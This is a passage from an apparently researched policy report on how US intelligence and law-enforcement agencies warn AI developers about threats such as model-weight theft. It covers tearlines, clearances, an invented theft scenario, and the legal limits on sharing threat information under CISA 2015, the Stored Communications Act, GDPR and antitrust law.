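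However, the list of what agencies may leave out of a tearline is a serious problem for warnings about model theft. Agencies may omit counterintelligence information, which would probably include a foreign spy agency's plan to steal an AI company's model. They may also omit material that a foreign government supplied under restrictions, and sensitive compartmented information, a category with extra access controls that covers many intercepted communications. An agency could therefore comply with the directive by issuing a tearline that omits most of what the company needs. The directive doesn't require these omissions, so an agency could also choose to include more.

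Another agency can ask for a better version by sending a request to a named contact at the originating agency. The request explains who will receive the tearline and why, and can suggest wording. The originator should reply to a routine request within seven days and to an urgent one within 24 hours. A request is urgent if there is an imminent threat to US persons or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. American law generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, so an imminent theft from an AI developer could qualify. If the originator refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. Agency heads can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

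These procedures are written for intelligence agencies, including the FBI's intelligence branch and the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office. CISA isn't an intelligence agency, so it would normally need the Homeland Security office to make requests on its behalf. The deadlines also don't apply to purely criminal investigations. If the FBI learned of a planned theft from an informant in an ordinary fraud case, Directive 209 wouldn't require it to write a tearline.

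Some reports can't be turned into a warning because every useful detail points back to the source. CSET accepts that agencies will have to withhold some intelligence from AI companies for this reason, but says they can still share what they have learned from running secure facilities. That could help a company design its storage system, but it wouldn't alert the company to an intrusion planned for a particular day.

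### Review, delivery and feedback

Before the warning leaves the government, lawyers check what it reveals about Americans. Tearlines that contain information about US persons must comply with privacy rules approved by the Attorney General, and a court order may forbid the release of some material. What the company may send back depends instead on the statutes that protect sharing.

Investigators also have to consider whether a warning would damage a criminal case. If a foreign agency has an engineer's password, the engineer may be a victim or may have sold it. If he is a victim, warning his manager could protect the model, but if he sold the password, the warning could alert him to the investigation. The FBI might want a few days to find out which is true before the company is warned, and the thieves could steal the model in that time.

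The best channel depends on how many companies are at risk. An FBI agent can visit a single target, while a published advisory suits a danger that many companies face, such as the distillation campaigns described in September 2026. Rosen and Covino propose in *After Mythos* that ODNI set up channels for sharing secret material with industry, modelled on the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative. CTIIC ran that initiative before its closure, so ODNI would have to find new staff and another office to run the work.

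An unclassified warning still needs some limit on where it goes, and most use the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from the international association of incident response teams that maintains the labels, defines them as follows:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
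| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The AMBER label can delay an AI developer in sharing a warning with its cloud provider. Under the label, "clients" means people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. A cloud provider is the developer's supplier, so the developer would need the sender's permission to show it an AMBER notice, even if the provider ran the machines that held the weights. The sender can avoid the delay by writing that permission into the notice or by sending copies to both companies.

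These labels are not security classifications, and they depend on trust. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) describes them as not legally binding, but promises that federal agencies will respect them on information that companies share voluntarily, unless this conflicts with law or policy. A developer that sends the FBI a report marked RED is therefore promised confidentiality only where law and policy allow it.

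The agent who delivers a warning can affect how much detail reaches the victim. For a 2019 audit of how the FBI notifies victims of cyber attacks, the Justice Department's inspector general interviewed 14 victims. Half said the notice had arrived too late or contained too little detail for "any meaningful remediation", according to Nextgov's *The FBI Takes Too Long to Alert Victims of Cyberattacks* (2019). The sample is small, but the audit, as quoted by CyberScoop, also found that agents often received leads with too little detail to pass on anything useful. The inspector general wanted notices to include network addresses and the time of the attack, which are among the first details sanitisation tends to remove.

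After a warning is delivered, the agency and the company should keep each other informed. If an agency changes its assessment of a source, Directive 209 requires it to tell everyone who received the tearline. A company that has shut down its storage system because of a warning would want to know if the source had made the information up. The agency needs to know whether the company found an intruder. The FBI used a database called Cyber Guardian to track its notifications, but the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) found the data unreliable. Agents made mistakes when typing in entries by hand, and the Department of Homeland Security wasn't entering its own information as required.

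### Clearing the recipient instead

The alternative is to let somebody at the company see secret material. Under Executive Order 13526, that person needs a favourable decision from an agency, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. An employee cleared to work on a military contract therefore has no automatic right to hear about a threat to the company's model weights, and may have no authority over the system that stores them.

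The White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) set up a programme for giving security clearances to people outside the federal government. An agency has to sponsor each person. The clearances usually go no higher than Secret, although the sponsor can make an exception for someone with a demonstrated need for Top Secret material. This limit matters because intelligence about a foreign spy agency's plans is often Top Secret. The programme was designed for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, but the Secretary of Homeland Security can include other people who need a clearance. A developer's head of security could therefore get one without waiting for the government to designate AI as a critical sector.

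A group of companies could also apply for clearances together. Executive Order 13691, published in the Federal Register (2015), encourages companies to form information-sharing organisations around any common interest, including a new threat. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether such an organisation and its members are eligible for clearances. A body like the Frontier Model Forum might count as such an organisation. The Director of National Intelligence would still control access to the most sensitive intelligence, so membership wouldn't entitle anyone to see NSA intercepts.

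The building needs approval as well as the person. The Defense Department or another responsible agency must inspect and accredit any private premises where people use or store classified material. Sensitive compartmented information requires a specially built room where people can't use their phones. A company without such a room can send its cleared officer to a government office, but she can't take the document away without authorisation. During an intrusion, she may have to drive there, memorise the important facts and drive back.

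Clearance rules are a particular difficulty for American AI companies because many of their researchers and engineers are foreign nationals, and the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions. The person who best understands how a company stores its weights may be Canadian or Indian and unable to attend a classified briefing. A company could move its few cleared employees into the jobs that control access to the weights. That would make warnings easier to use, but it would mean choosing people for important technical jobs partly by nationality. The government also examines foreign ownership before it clears a company's premises, so a developer with large foreign investors might have to accept restrictions.

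Agencies can in some cases share classified information with people who lack a full clearance. They can give a temporary read-in to someone who signs a nondisclosure agreement, which allows access to particular information for a short time. State election officials received classified briefings this way in 2018. Executive Order 13526 also lets the head of an agency authorise disclosure to people who wouldn't otherwise be eligible, in response to an "imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland". This applies even if the report has an ORCON marking. The agency must reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information remains classified.

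Model theft doesn't usually threaten life directly, so an official would have to rely on "defense of the homeland". That argument would be fairly strong for a model that could help an enemy attack power stations, and weaker for one that is mainly good at writing software. In either case, an official might hesitate to make the argument for the first time in the middle of the night.

A government can also use secret information to protect a company without letting the company see it. The 2013 executive order expanded a programme called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which gave classified technical information to approved security providers so that they could protect their customers. A cloud provider with cleared staff could similarly block a hostile server's network address for an AI developer without telling the developer why. This approach doesn't work for a stolen password, because the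 developer has to replace it.

### One invented report in four versions

The following example is invented, including the company and the people. Larkfield is an AI developer in San Francisco with forty storage engineers. Its largest model, Osprey, has one trillion parameters. On a Monday, the NSA writes this report.

> **Original report: TOP SECRET, ORCON (invented).** On Monday NSA intercepted messages between two Country X intelligence officers on an app they believe is secure. Their service has the password and a working session cookie of Tom Hale, a storage engineer at Larkfield. It took both from his home laptop, which it still controls. It plans to log in from a rented server at 1 a.m. on Sunday and copy the weights of Osprey. The messages include the server's address. One officer said Larkfield does not check transfers by its backup system.

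A session cookie is a small file that keeps a user logged in, so the thieves may not need the code from Hale's phone. With this report, Larkfield could end his session, take away the laptop, block the server and watch the backup system within about an hour. But nobody at Larkfield is allowed to read it, so the FBI asks for a version it can share, and the NSA supplies one, called a tearline.

> **Tearline: SECRET (invented).** A foreign intelligence service has a Larkfield storage engineer's working log-in details and intends to use them within days to copy an advanced model. It may use the backup system to avoid detection. The source is potentially credible.

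The tearline omits the interception, the country, the engineer's name, the laptop, the server and the hour. Larkfield's head of security, Maria Chen, has a Secret clearance and can read it in an approved room. She learns that a government is involved and that the backup system needs attention. She has to suspect all forty engineers' accounts, and she can't show the text to the people who manage those accounts. She could order new passwords for everyone, but she doesn't know about the laptop, and if Hale types his new password on it, the thieves will have that one too.

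The FBI therefore invites her to its San Francisco office. The NSA has agreed to let the agents tell her a little more, on condition that she takes no notes away.

> **Spoken briefing: SECRET (invented).** The account belongs to Tom Hale. We have no evidence that he is helping them. His home laptop is not safe. Finish the work by Friday evening, and treat the whole storage team alike so that nobody can tell whose account we are worried about. You must not tell your staff why.

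Chen still doesn't know the country or the server's address, and she has to rely on her memory. But she can ask questions, which a document doesn't allow. She might find out whether to search for other stolen accounts, or mention that the backup system belongs to a cloud provider the FBI hasn't contacted. She can examine Hale's recent log-ins herself and order a security reset for the whole team. The arrangement depends on one person, though. If Chen is on a flight to London, the agents may have nobody else at Larkfield they can tell.

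The FBI also prepares a notice for the engineers and the cloud provider.

> **Notice: UNCLASSIFIED, TLP:AMBER (invented).** An unidentified group may have working log-in details for staff with access to your model storage. By Friday evening, end all active sessions for those staff and replace their passwords and security keys, using only company-managed computers. Stop large outgoing transfers, including those by backup systems, unless two people approve them. Check for log-ins from unfamiliar addresses since the start of last month. You may share this notice with the cloud providers that host your storage. Send anything you find to the FBI contact who gave you this notice.

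This version leaves out the most information about the thieves. Larkfield doesn't learn that they work for a government, which account they have or which model they want, so it can't block the server or concentrate on Hale. Acting on the notice also means interrupting the work of forty engineers, and Larkfield may take it less seriously because the word "may" and an unidentified group could apply to a large technology company in any week.

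Even so, the notice gives Larkfield a good chance of preventing the theft. The instruction to use company computers keeps the new passwords off Hale's laptop without mentioning the laptop, and the Friday deadline leaves a day to spare before the planned log-in. A writer can often preserve the value of a secret fact by turning it into an instruction. The notice also reaches the cloud provider, which neither Chen nor the tearline could do. It would be best to brief Chen as well as send the notice. She would learn from the briefing how seriously to take the notice, and she could hand the notice to her staff.

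### Warning time and copying time

Osprey's weights would take up about 2 terabytes. One trillion parameters at two bytes each make two trillion bytes, or sixteen trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy them:

| Sustained speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | About 18½ days |
| 100 megabits a second | About 44 hours |
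| 1 gigabit a second | About 4½ hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | About 27 minutes |

A data centre's internet connection can be much faster than 10 gigabits a second, and a smaller model, or one stored at one byte per parameter, would take less time to copy. But thieves may copy slowly to avoid being noticed, and they first have to find the weights and gain access to them. Those preparations can take far longer than the copying, and they give an intelligence service its best opportunity to send a useful warning.

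Once thieves have begun copying a model's weights, the official deadlines are usually too long to stop them. At any speed above about 185 megabits a second, they could finish within the 24 hours that an agency has to answer an urgent request for a tearline. Above about 26 megabits a second, they could finish within the seven days allowed for a routine request. After the agency provides the tearline, the FBI still has to review it and find the right person at the company. In 2019 the inspector general was still recommending that the FBI set standards for how quickly it notified victims. New clearances would take too long to help. The 2013 order told the Department of Homeland Security to speed them up for infrastructure companies but set no time limit.

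In the invented case, the agencies learn of the plan almost six days before the theft. If the FBI marks its request as urgent on Monday, it should have a tearline by Tuesday, three days before the Friday deadline. If somebody marks the request as routine, the NSA could reply the following Monday and still comply with the directive, but the weights could have been stolen by Sunday morning.

Larkfield can improve its chances without any secret information. If it limited unapproved transfers out of its weight storage to 10 megabits a second, a thief using that route would need more than two weeks to copy Osprey, so even a routine tearline could arrive before the copy was complete.

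## What does the law let companies and agencies tell each other?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets American companies share the technical signs of a hacking attempt with each other and with the government at little legal risk. Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computers, so it fits some of the dangers from AI badly. It may cover a distillation campaign or a jailbreak, depending on the details, but it doesn't cover a user's questions about a pathogen. A developer can volunteer those questions to the authorities in an emergency, but otherwise it would be safer to wait for a warrant.

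Companies also can't be sure how long the Act will last. Under the latest extension it expires on 11 December 2026, and by early November Congress had not agreed to renew it.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Lawyers often call the Act "CISA 2015" because it shares its initials with the agency CISA. It lets companies share two kinds of information for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase overrides privacy statutes that might otherwise forbid the sharing.

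One kind is a cyber threat indicator, which is information necessary to describe or identify a threat to a computer system. The Act's list includes hostile scanning of a network, a security weakness, a method of defeating a security control, a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, and the harm an attack caused, including what was stolen. It also includes any other attribute of a threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it.

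The other kind is a defensive measure, meaning an action, device, signature or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks a hostile address. A tool that damages or breaks into someone else's computer doesn't count, so companies can't claim protection for helping each other hack back.

Both definitions depend on how the Act defines a cybersecurity threat. The term means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. The Act excludes an action that "solely" violates consumer terms of service or a consumer licence.

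Before sharing anything, a company must check for and remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. In a report about a fraudulent email, for example, the company would keep the sender's address but normally remove the name of the employee who received it. It can use software to do this. The duty is fairly light because it covers only what the company knows at the time.

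A company that follows these rules gets several protections. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over its sharing or its security monitoring of its own systems. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. Federal, state and local bodies can't release the material under freedom of information laws, and sharing it doesn't waive the company's trade secret protection or legal privilege. Regulators can't use an indicator to punish the company's lawful activities, although they can use it when they write cybersecurity rules.

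Federal agencies can use information they receive under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) for cybersecurity, to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to prosecute crimes such as espionage and theft of trade secrets. A developer's report that someone stole its model weights could therefore help convict the thief. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes agencies as limited to the cybersecurity use, which is somewhat narrower than what the Act allows.

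A company reporting to the government normally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA runs, to be protected from lawsuits. If a developer emails an FBI agent instead, the information stays confidential but the developer may lose that protection. Lawsuit protection does cover follow-up conversations about something the company has already submitted, and sharing with another company or an ISAC. The Act doesn't require anyone to share information, or require a company that receives an indicator to act on it or warn anyone else.

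### Five items an AI developer might share

The table applies the definitions to five items. Courts have had little chance to consider the AI cases, so the entries are interpretations of the statute's text.

| Item | Does the Act cover it? | Safest version to share |
|---|---|---|
| A malware fingerprint | Clearly | The fingerprint and the type of machine it affects |
| A list of stolen access keys | Clearly, if the list only identifies the keys | Enough of each key for its issuer to recognise and cancel it |
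| A cluster of accounts suspected of distillation | Arguably | Network addresses, timing and patterns of questions, without customers' names |
| A jailbreak | Arguably, depending on what it unlocks | The method, without the conversation in which it appeared |
| A user's questions about a pathogen | No | None under this Act |

A malware fingerprint is a short string of characters, calculated from a harmful file, that other companies can use to recognise identical copies. It identifies a threat, and it becomes part of a defensive measure once a company loads it into a scanner. It contains no personal data.

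An access key is a long password that a program uses to reach a model or a storage system. A list of stolen keys describes what an attack took, which the definition of an indicator expressly includes. But an indicator must be *necessary* to describe the threat, and the issuer can usually recognise a key from part of it. Sending complete, working keys to five companies would be harder to justify, and would create five more places from which thieves could steal them.

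The distillation case is harder to decide. Suppose a developer finds forty accounts that send similar questions day and night from a few addresses. It could argue that the false names and rented addresses defeat the controls that keep banned users out, and that the campaign extracts confidential information from its system. A lawyer for the account holders would answer that they paid for every answer, damaged nothing and never touched the weights, so they only broke the terms of service. The exclusion applies to *consumer* terms, so it might apply to a cheap personal subscription but not to a business contract for bulk access. Evidence of stolen keys, stolen payment cards or hacked accounts would greatly strengthen the developer's case.

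Antitrust law also complicates sharing warnings about distillation. The Act doesn't permit competitors to exchange customer lists. A file of forty thousand accounts, most of them innocent, might look like a customer list, though a file of forty suspicious accounts doesn't look much like one.

Whether the Act covers sharing a jailbreak method, such as many-shot jailbreaking, depends on what the safeguard was protecting. The Act covers methods of defeating a "security control", which it defines as something that protects an information system or the information in it. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files fits that definition. One that makes a chatbot explain how to prepare a poison probably doesn't, because the computer is working normally and the danger is to people. The legal risk of sharing is small in either case, because a technical description of the method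 needn't contain personal data and few other laws would stop a developer from sharing it.

A user's questions about a pathogen fall outside the Act because they don't threaten a computer system. The Act does let agencies use an indicator they already hold to respond to a specific threat involving a weapon of mass destruction, but that provision doesn't make questions about a pathogen count as indicators.

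Sharing something the Act doesn't cover may still be legal, but the Act won't override other laws, so the developer has to check each one that might apply.

### Expiry and renewal

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025. Since then it has lapsed twice.

| Period | Was the Act in force? |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | No, it lapsed during a government shutdown |
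| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Yes, under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | No |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Yes, under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Yes, under a third extension |
| From 12 December 2026 | Only if Congress renews it |

The second extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that kept sharing during the gaps therefore got their protection back, but they couldn't have known this at the time. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the extension changed only the date, leaving the definitions as Congress wrote them in 2015.

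The harm done by the lapses is hard to judge. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the first lapse's effect on sharing "appears to have been limited". That may be because companies expected Congress to restore the law, in which case a longer lapse could do more damage. Wiley Rein, a firm that advises companies on the Act, credits it with helping companies and the FBI respond to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Some of that cooperation might have happened without the Act.

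Congress has passed short extensions easily. The Senate approved the third by 90 votes to 6 as part of a wider funding bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*. A long extension has been harder to pass because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants to address free speech concerns in the same bill. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes him as a roadblock to otherwise bipartisan efforts. In July, industry groups warned House leaders that another lapse would also endanger GOLD EAGLE, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

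In November, the annual defence bill was the most promising route to extending the Act. Section 1706 of the House-passed version would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to support the section. The Senate hadn't started debating its own version. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains that Democrats had blocked debate in July over military action involving Iran and the bill's total cost. The Act could therefore expire because of a dispute unrelated to cybersecurity.

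Section 1706 would also add a definition of AI, update the government's sharing procedures and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. MeriTalk's description doesn't mention any change that would extend the Act to distillation or biological misuse. If there is no such change, renewal would keep the protection for malware fingerprints until 2035 but leave protection for the AI items as uncertain as it is now.

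If the Act expires, information that companies shared beforehand remains protected. Companies could still warn each other afterwards, but their lawyers would have to consider privacy, antitrust and disclosure law separately. That could take days, which is too long for the victim of an intrusion to wait.

### Handing over what users typed

The main American law on users' messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when companies that offer communication or storage services to the public can disclose the contents of customers' messages. Congress wrote it with email and remote computing in mind. Unlike an email provider, a company running a chatbot is also, in a sense, the recipient of the message. It is unsettled how far the statute protects prompts, and a cautious developer would assume that they are protected.

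The statute treats contents differently from records, such as a customer's name, payment details and log-in addresses. A company generally needs an exception to volunteer records to the government, but not to give them to another private company. American law can therefore make it easier for a developer to share the identity of a suspicious account's owner with a rival than with the FBI. Privacy promises to customers, state laws or antitrust law may still prevent the developer from sharing it with the rival.

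The emergency exception lets a company give contents or records to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If a user says he will release a pathogen in a stadium on Saturday, the developer can call the FBI at once. A student's question about how a virus spreads isn't an emergency. A user who has spent three weeks asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen, without mentioning a target or a date, falls between these two cases. Even when the danger is plain, the exception doesn't require the developer to report it.

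The exception doesn't let the developer show the conversation to other developers. The developer could close the user's account and perhaps share the account details with a rival, but it would have trouble explaining why the user was dangerous.

A separate exception lets a company make disclosures needed to protect its own rights or property. It covers many distillation and theft cases, but it leaves a gap when one company holds evidence of a threat to another. If the chatbot in the OpenAI recorder case was OpenAI's own, OpenAI could probably have used this exception to report the suspicious prompts. A rival running the chatbot would have had more difficulty, because the property at risk wasn't its own and nobody's life was in danger. It could have disclosed the prompts under a warrant, but the FBI wouldn't have known to seek one.

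#### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a company that reads its own logs for its own reasons. But courts can treat the company as an agent of the government if officials instigated the search and the company carried it out mainly to help them. A judge might then exclude the evidence from trial.

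This affects how an agency should word a warning. If the FBI gave a developer twelve phrases and asked it to search every conversation for them, a defendant could argue that the FBI had searched millions of people without a warrant. The argument would be weaker if the FBI described the danger and the developer decided for itself what to look for. When the FBI has a suspect, it can ask a judge for a warrant covering that person's account.

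In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to look at images that Google's software had flagged as child abuse material and sent to the authorities without any Google employee opening them. Other appeals courts have been more lenient. Google's software had matched known images, which is more reliable than using a filter to guess whether a conversation is about weapons. A developer would be wise to have an employee read a flagged conversation before reporting it.

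The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection to the United States. The problem is therefore most serious when a suspected attacker is in Ohio, and much less serious when the accounts used for distillation are run from China.

#### Users in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an American developer that offers its model to people in the EU. It covers names, prompts and often network addresses, so even a technical warning may contain personal data. The developer needs a legal basis for sharing that data. Protecting network security and reporting possible crimes to the authorities both count as legitimate interests, which can provide that basis. The developer must still share no more than is necessary and weigh its reasons against the user's rights.

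Extra restrictions apply to data about suspected crimes and to sending personal data outside Europe. A demand from an American agency or court doesn't by itself justify sending personal data to the United States. The largest fines are €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer might therefore send American agencies the pattern behind a distillation campaign immediately but hold back European users' details until its lawyers have checked them.

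The EU's Digital Services Act requires more sharing than American law in one respect. A hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or courts. It is unclear whether every chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### Warnings between competitors

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. The 2015 Act removes the antitrust risk of sharing indicators and defensive measures, but ordinary antitrust law would still apply to most warnings about biological misuse. The risk is probably low if developers exchange only technical details. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because it differs from exchanging prices or business plans.

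Developers would take a greater risk if they agreed on what to do about a warning. Suppose three of them learn that a reseller's accounts are feeding a distillation campaign. Each can examine the evidence and decide on its own to cut the reseller off, but if they agree to do it together, the reseller may accuse them of a boycott, which the Act doesn't permit.

Some developers want broader protection. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals can coordinate on safety measures, but that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether it would strengthen the largest companies. Part of that debate concerns agreements to slow down AI development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes these as a significant antitrust risk because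 they could count as agreements to restrict output. Telling a rival about a stolen key doesn't reduce anyone's output, so a waiver limited to threat warnings would be easier to defend than one that also covered the pace of development.

### The council that closed and its replacement

From 2006 until March 2025, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let companies from 16 sectors, including energy, water and finance, discuss their weaknesses with government officials in private. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires groups that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings and hold them in public, but CIPAC was exempt.

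Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC and several other advisory bodies, calling them unnecessary. Her decision didn't stop agencies from sending warnings. CISA (2024) had explained that meetings needed CIPAC's exemption only if they were intended to produce joint advice, not if they were held just to give information or a briefing. The FBI could still legally tell a power company that hackers were in its network. Companies did lose a protected way to work out with officials what a threat meant and recommend a response.

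Companies nevertheless became more cautious. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the oil and natural gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until legal protections returned. CIPAC's closure may also have affected the warnings companies received from the government. Just after it closed, CyberScoop's *Trade groups worry information sharing will worsen without critical infrastructure panel* reported that Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had told Congress that "we get more information from the government because it exists".

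Accounts of ANCHOR-CI, CIPAC's replacement, appear to contradict each other. FDD writes that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes the missing protection as a shield against antitrust and regulatory trouble. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to address the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, which serves water companies, was also concerned about the missing protections and the framework's limited term.

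The two sides seem to be describing different protections. The official notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its meetings can be private. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) gave CIPAC the same exemption, but it didn't grant immunity from lawsuits or antitrust claims either. It told participants to mark information that other laws protected, such as cyber threat indicators and trade secrets. DHS renewed the charter in 2024, and that version may have differed.

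On this evidence, ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability shield that industry wants, but CIPAC may never have provided one by itself. Companies may have felt safe under CIPAC because they combined private meetings with protections from other laws, such as the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which limits the release and use of security information that companies volunteer. Congress would probably have to pass a law to give ANCHOR-CI's members real immunity, because a department can't normally cancel other people's right to sue.

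Holding a meeting in private doesn't guarantee that its records will stay secret, either. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA official, calls it a common misconception that the exemption also covers the Freedom of Information Act. Officials can withhold trade secrets and classified material when responding to a request, but they have to decide what qualifies. A developer that told a council meeting about a break-in would be less certain of confidentiality than if it had submitted the same facts as indicators under the 2015 Act.

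Markwayne Mullin, who succeeded Noem, called the framework a "game changer" that would bring the right people together, Edwards reported. The former CISA official suggests that it could host a council on AI threats across several sectors. Developers and operators could then advise the government together in private, even if their legal risks stayed the same. The White House AI task force was still discussing those risks in November.

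### Limits on what agencies can say

Federal ethics rules require officials to act impartially and not to give any private organisation preferential treatment. An agency can still warn only the company that hackers are targeting, but a problem arises when several competitors face the same danger. If the NSA found a weakness in storage software that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used, and told only the one with the closest defence ties, the other two could fairly complain. They might lose customers as well as data. The agency could reduce the problem by telling all three at the same time, unless the need for secrecy was a good reason not to.

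Council membership can create the same unfairness, because AI companies with a seat could hear about a threat before those without one. CIPAC's charter barred participants from seeking preferential treatment or using the council to pursue government contracts. Industry groups used to choose their own representatives, but under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director approves the members. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the process must be consistent so that membership doesn't depend on whether an agency favours a company.

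Agencies also have to protect what each company tells them. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. If Anthropic reported a break-in, CISA could tell OpenAI how the hackers got in but would have to leave out confidential details of Anthropic's storage design. The Privacy Act restricts what agencies can reveal from their files about American citizens and permanent residents. If an agency suspected an engineer of working for a foreign government, it would need one of the Act's exceptions to show his employer the file.

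Secrecy rules are stricter for criminal investigations. Prosecutors and agents generally can't disclose what happens before a grand jury, the group of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. An exception lets prosecutors share information about foreign spying or sabotage with other officials who could help prevent it, but it doesn't cover sharing with private companies. If the FBI learned of a plan to steal model weights only through a witness's grand jury testimony, it might need a judge's permission to warn the developer. It could warn the developer more freely if an informant had separately told it the same thing.

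When investigators obtain a warrant for a customer's account, a judge can also order the provider not to tell anyone that the warrant exists. A developer under such an order couldn't tell its rivals that the FBI was investigating a customer suspected of distillation. It could probably still share suspicious patterns it had found itself, but its lawyers would have to make sure the warning didn't reveal the warrant.

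## How well have warning centres worked for other industries?

Legal permission to share warnings doesn't make them useful. The most promising American scheme privately tells organisations when criminals are already in their networks and what to do about it. The largest automated scheme has shared millions of technical signs of threats, but it lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024. Users complained that most of the signs came with too little explanation. It is hard to say how much harm any of these schemes has prevented.

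Apart from the war in Ukraine, all the cases here are American.

### Millions of indicators, few participants

The Department of Homeland Security started Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016, and CISA now runs it. A participant's computer submits an indicator, and the system checks it for personal information, hides the sender's identity and passes it to the other participants' computers almost immediately. The service is free and unclassified.

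The department's inspector general (DHS OIG), an independent auditor, reviews the service every two years. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The last column includes defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
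| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Two contributors account for most of the swings in volume. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part in 2022. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 percent of that year's public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Those shares come to about 4.4 million indicators in each collection, and the total adds the two collections together, so CISA probably counted most of the platform's indicators twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

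The earlier totals are also doubtful. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not trace the 2019 and 2020 figures back to the databases. In 2018, a staff shortage had led CISA to shut down the dashboard that produced such reports.

For the 2022 audit, auditors also asked three federal departments and five other organisations about the quality of the information. The organisations generally said that it wasn't consistently useful. Most indicators lacked the context that a security team needs to decide what to do. For example, a network address with no explanation might belong to a hacker's own server, or to a rented machine that a hacker used briefly last year and a legitimate business uses now. Some indicators turned out to be harmless, and a company that blocked them could cut off legitimate traffic.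 Eight organisations is a small sample, but the inspector general had reported the same problems two years earlier.

CISA responded by improving its list of addresses known to be safe. In March 2022 it launched a new version of the feed, with more room for context and a score showing whether other sources supported an indicator. Users have since told CISA that the volume of indicators is less of a problem than picking out the ones relevant to their sector. A hospital with limited space on its security equipment can't load every indicator, so it may prefer a smaller feed made for hospitals.

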